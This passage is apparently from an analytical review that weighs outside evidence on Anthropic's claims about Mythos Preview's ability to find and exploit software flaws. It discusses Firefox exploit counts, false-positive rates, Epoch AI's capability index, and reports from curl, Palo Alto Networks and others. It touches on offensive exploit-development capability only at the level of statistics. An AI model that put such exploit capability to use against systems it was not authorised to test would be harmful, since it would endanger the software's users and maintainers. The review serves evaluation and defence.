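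flyingpenguin's best point concerns the 181 Firefox exploits. That number counts successful runs out of 250, or 72.4%, and not different flaws. Nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, and when Anthropic removed those two, the success rate fell to 4.4%. The test also left out the sandbox that would normally contain an attack on the browser, as Carlini and colleagues say in a footnote.

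flyingpenguin concludes that the model's advantage was negligible, which goes too far. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked out the same two flaws and could not turn them into working exploits, while Mythos Preview did so again and again. That is a real difference in exploit development. It is much weaker evidence that Mythos Preview could exploit a wide range of flaws.

### What Anthropic released later

Anthropic had promised a public report within 90 days and published a first one after 45. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. It did not break that total down by partner. It gave much more detail about Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects:

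| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated that severe by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Assessed, mostly by six outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | about 530 |
| Patched | 75 |
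| Patched, with a public advisory | 65 |

The last three rows include some flaws that Anthropic reported without a human assessment because the maintainers had asked for that.

These numbers provide most of the data that sceptics said was lacking in April. The false-positive rate was 9.4%, which is low for a search of this size. The severity ratings look less reliable than they did at launch, when reviewers agreed with the model 89% of the time. At that rate, reviewers would have confirmed at least 89% of these flaws as high or critical, but they confirmed only 62.4%. The comparison is rough because the two samples may have contained different mixes of flaws, but the April figure was a poor guide to the larger set.

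Anthropic estimated that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws would prove high or critical in severity (6,202 × 0.624). This assumes that the unassessed flaws would be confirmed at the same rate as the assessed ones. Even if their rate were somewhat lower, "thousands" was probably right for open-source software alone. The public could check only the 65 flaws with advisories.

### Epoch AI's index

By May, sceptics could also point out that GPT-5.5, which was already on general release, scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several benchmarks, and that no catastrophe had followed. Epoch AI examined this in its June review by combining about fifteen benchmarks into one index, the Cyber-ECI, a cybersecurity version of its general Epoch Capabilities Index.

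A simple average of the scores would mislead, because most models have taken only some of the tests and some tests are much harder than others. The general index instead gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then looks for the values that best reproduce the known scores:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose the slope is 1 and a new model raises capability from 3 to 4. On an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0, the expected score rises from 95% to 98%. On a hard one with a difficulty of 4, it rises from 27% to 50%. The same improvement looks much smaller on the easy benchmark, which is why GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had seemed so close on benchmarks that were nearly saturated.

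On the Cyber-ECI, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, which would have reached the same level around November 2026. The 90% interval is 3 to 13 months, or July 2026 to May 2027. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The two intervals overlap slightly, but the gap between the models is probably more certain than the overlap suggests, because an error in the trend line would shift both estimates in the same direction.

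People also confused different versions of Mythos Preview. Some published scores came from an early internal version, which was close to GPT-5.5. Partners received a much stronger version on 7 April, and the 7-month estimate refers to that one. The better range results that AISI reported in May came from a newer checkpoint that Anthropic had given it, but Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* said that Mythos was "already improving on its own".

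Much of the data behind the index came from Anthropic. Mythos Preview's lead depended heavily on four tests: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-bench and AISI's ranges. Anthropic itself ran the model on all of these except AISI's ranges. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, criticizes evaluations of such models more generally because most rely mainly on what developers report.

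The gaps here are too large for that to matter much. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 ExploitGym tasks and Opus 4.6 on only 15. Mythos Preview also had a large lead on ExploitBench, whose creators checked the results and transcripts. AISI ran its own tests and found a step up over previous models in a field that was already improving quickly.

### Separating ability from spending

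The index provides little evidence about discovery, since most of its benchmarks start from a known flaw. To assess discovery, Epoch AI looked at public records of high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 notable organisations. In April the number of these flaws was 142% above the 2025 average, and in May it was 262% above.

That is a striking rise, but the number of flaws an organisation publishes depends on how hard it looks as well as on its tools:

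flaws published = spending on the search × flaws found per dollar × share of them published

The May figure is 3.62 times the baseline. Organisations could have reached it by spending 3.62 times as much on searches that were no more productive than before, or by doubling their spending and using a model that found 1.81 times as many flaws per dollar. The public records fit both explanations equally well. Project Glasswing's credits must have increased spending a good deal, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. The explanations became harder to tell apart in June, when Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

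The first thorough search with a new tool also turns up flaws that have built up over many years. Part of the surge may therefore be a backlog that organisations can clear only once.

Mozilla's record for Firefox is more informative because it covers one team over several months. Wiblin puts Mozilla's security fixes at about 25 a month in 2025. They rose to about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when the team was using a new scanning system and Opus 4.6. In April they reached 423, of which 271 came from Mythos Preview. He concludes that the scanning system and the new model each made a large difference. That seems likely, but the model's share can't be determined without the number of runs or the cost in each month.

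Carlini and colleagues gave each model one run at each of roughly 7,000 starting points in about 1,000 open-source projects. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity. Mythos Preview caused 595 at those levels and also took full control of ten programs, which neither of the other models did. Epoch AI thinks this test may be the closest thing to a discovery benchmark that models have not yet saturated.

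The models had equal numbers of attempts, but Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, so a defender could have bought several Opus 4.6 runs for the price of one Mythos Preview run. The test is also private, and it measures exploitation as well as discovery.

*Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the only comparison here that also adjusts for cost. XBOW tested the models on open-source web applications with known flaws and counted a success only if the agent proved the flaw within 80 actions. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both could read the source code.

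When XBOW compared the models at equal estimated cost, Mythos Preview was no longer the best. Giving a cheaper model more time could produce better results for less money, and Ziegler thought GPT-5.5 would often be the better choice. In its May update, Anthropic quoted XBOW's praise, "a significant step up over all existing models," but left out the cost finding.

XBOW has its own commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells a scaffold that can run many models. Its benchmark also favours systems that can probe a live website. The extra cost might be easier to justify for a company auditing its own source code, the task where Ziegler found Mythos Preview strongest.

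### What organisations found in their own code

Reports from users add evidence about false positives, which benchmarks often ignore. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs with the model, 400 of them of high or critical severity. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare's team considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic did not give the rate.

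Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks scanned more than 130 products in a month and found 75 real flaws, with a false-positive rate of about 30%. Those figures imply roughly 107 reports, 32 of them wrong. The false-positive rate fell when staff gave the models more information about the products. The company had also spent a lot of time building the scanning software around the models.

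Neither figure measures Mythos Preview alone, because Palo Alto Networks also used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to its *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026). The size of the increase also depends on whether flaws or public records are counted. The "7x" compares 75 flaws with the usual 5 to 10 a month. The company's *Unit 42 Threat Bulletin* (2026) groups the same 75 flaws into 26 public records, which is more than five times the usual monthly total of fewer than five. flyingpenguin argues that the company's own advisory feed contradicts its account.

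The best-known disappointing result came from curl, a data transfer tool installed on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), describes a report he received from someone who had run the model on curl's code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false positives and one an ordinary bug. Epoch AI's review counts all four rejected findings as false positives. The report Stenberg received also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any mistakes. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model was much better than earlier AI tools and called the excitement "primarily marketing".

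Defenders of the model reply that curl was an exceptionally hard target. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a former penetration tester, notes that curl is heavily audited and has far fewer features to attack than a browser or an operating system. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes to curl in under a year.

Later events weaken this defence. Volunteers kept searching, and SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, including one from 2001. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced another 22 for October, one of them of high severity. Some of these may have entered the code after May, but the flaw from 2001 was already there when Mythos Preview scanned the code. A shortage of flaws therefore can't fully explain the result, and a single scan is also a weak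 test of any agent.

In November, Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, described a much larger batch of reports from an Anthropic scanning service. He doesn't think the company has said which model it uses, so this is not direct evidence about Mythos Preview. It does show how much a false-positive rate depends on the question:

| Reports reviewed | Described a real problem | Confirmed at the claimed level |
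|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scan, 1,752 | 90.6% | 62.4% were high or critical |
| Palo Alto Networks, several models, about 107 | about 70% | Not given |
| curl in May, 5 | 2 (40%) | 1 (20%) was a vulnerability |
| curl in November, model not named, 45 | 41 (91%) | 5 (11%) were vulnerabilities |

Anthropic could describe the November batch as 91% accurate, while a maintainer could describe it as 89% wrong. Stenberg thinks the reports were high in quality but labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. He adds that curl had recently raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability.

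### Could small models have found the same flaws?

AISLE, a start-up that sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws, tested whether Mythos Preview was needed to detect such flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the code containing each of two flaws that Anthropic had showcased and asked eight small or inexpensive models to look for security problems. All eight, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, found the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Only one fully explained the subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

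Fort acknowledged that he had not tested whether these models could search a whole project. He argues that good software around a model can narrow the search, so the system matters more than the model.

Critics answered that choosing the right piece of code is most of the work. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* adds that AISLE's question about the OpenBSD code included a hint about the kind of mistake to look for.

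At a reader's suggestion, AISLE also tested the models on the repaired FreeBSD code. Six models had three attempts each, and they correctly flagged the original code in all 18. But they also reported a vulnerability in the repaired version in 12 of 18 attempts, according to a commenter's count in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*. If only one of a project's 1,000 functions were flawed, a model with that error rate would raise about 667 alarms to find it. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary code that had never contained a flaw. Even so, finding the bug in a selected snippet is clearly not enough to show that a model can usefully search a whole project.

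Semgrep, which sells code-scanning products, ran a test closer to Anthropic's. According to the same essay, it gave other models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files containing the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed them to the right function.

That is better evidence than AISLE's snippets, but it isn't conclusive. Mythos Preview's OpenBSD discovery came from about a thousand runs across the project, at a total cost of just under $20,000. A model that failed in a handful of attempts might have succeeded with a comparable budget. AISLE later built a scanner to do the narrowing down. Its essay *System Over Model* reports that the scanner found the FreeBSD flaw again with inexpensive models, but AISLE made no such claim for the OpenBSD flaw.

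### What the evidence confirmed, narrowed and left undecided

The outside evidence supports some parts of Anthropic's claims much better than others:

| Part of the claim | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Much better than earlier models at developing exploits | Confirmed | Large leads on ExploitGym and ExploitBench, and AISI's own tests |
| Thousands of high-severity flaws | Narrowed | Most reports were real, but reviewers rejected or downgraded over a third of those they assessed |
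| 181 working Firefox exploits | Narrowed | Nearly all came from two flaws, with the browser's sandbox absent |
| Exploitable flaws in every major operating system and browser | Undecided | Anthropic withheld most of the details while the flaws were unpatched |
| A leap in finding flaws | Undecided | Spending rose at the same time, and XBOW found better value elsewhere |

Epoch AI suspects that the model's advantage in discovery came mostly from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. The evidence for fewer false alarms is fairly good, despite curl's five reports. The evidence for better severity judgments is weaker, because outside reviewers downgraded many of the model's ratings and Ziegler found that it tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings.

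The unresolved question about discovery matters most to organisations that never had access to Mythos Preview. If much of the surge came from searching harder, they could have gained much of the benefit from models already on sale. Carlini and colleagues gave them similar advice at the launch, reporting that Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws "almost everywhere we looked".
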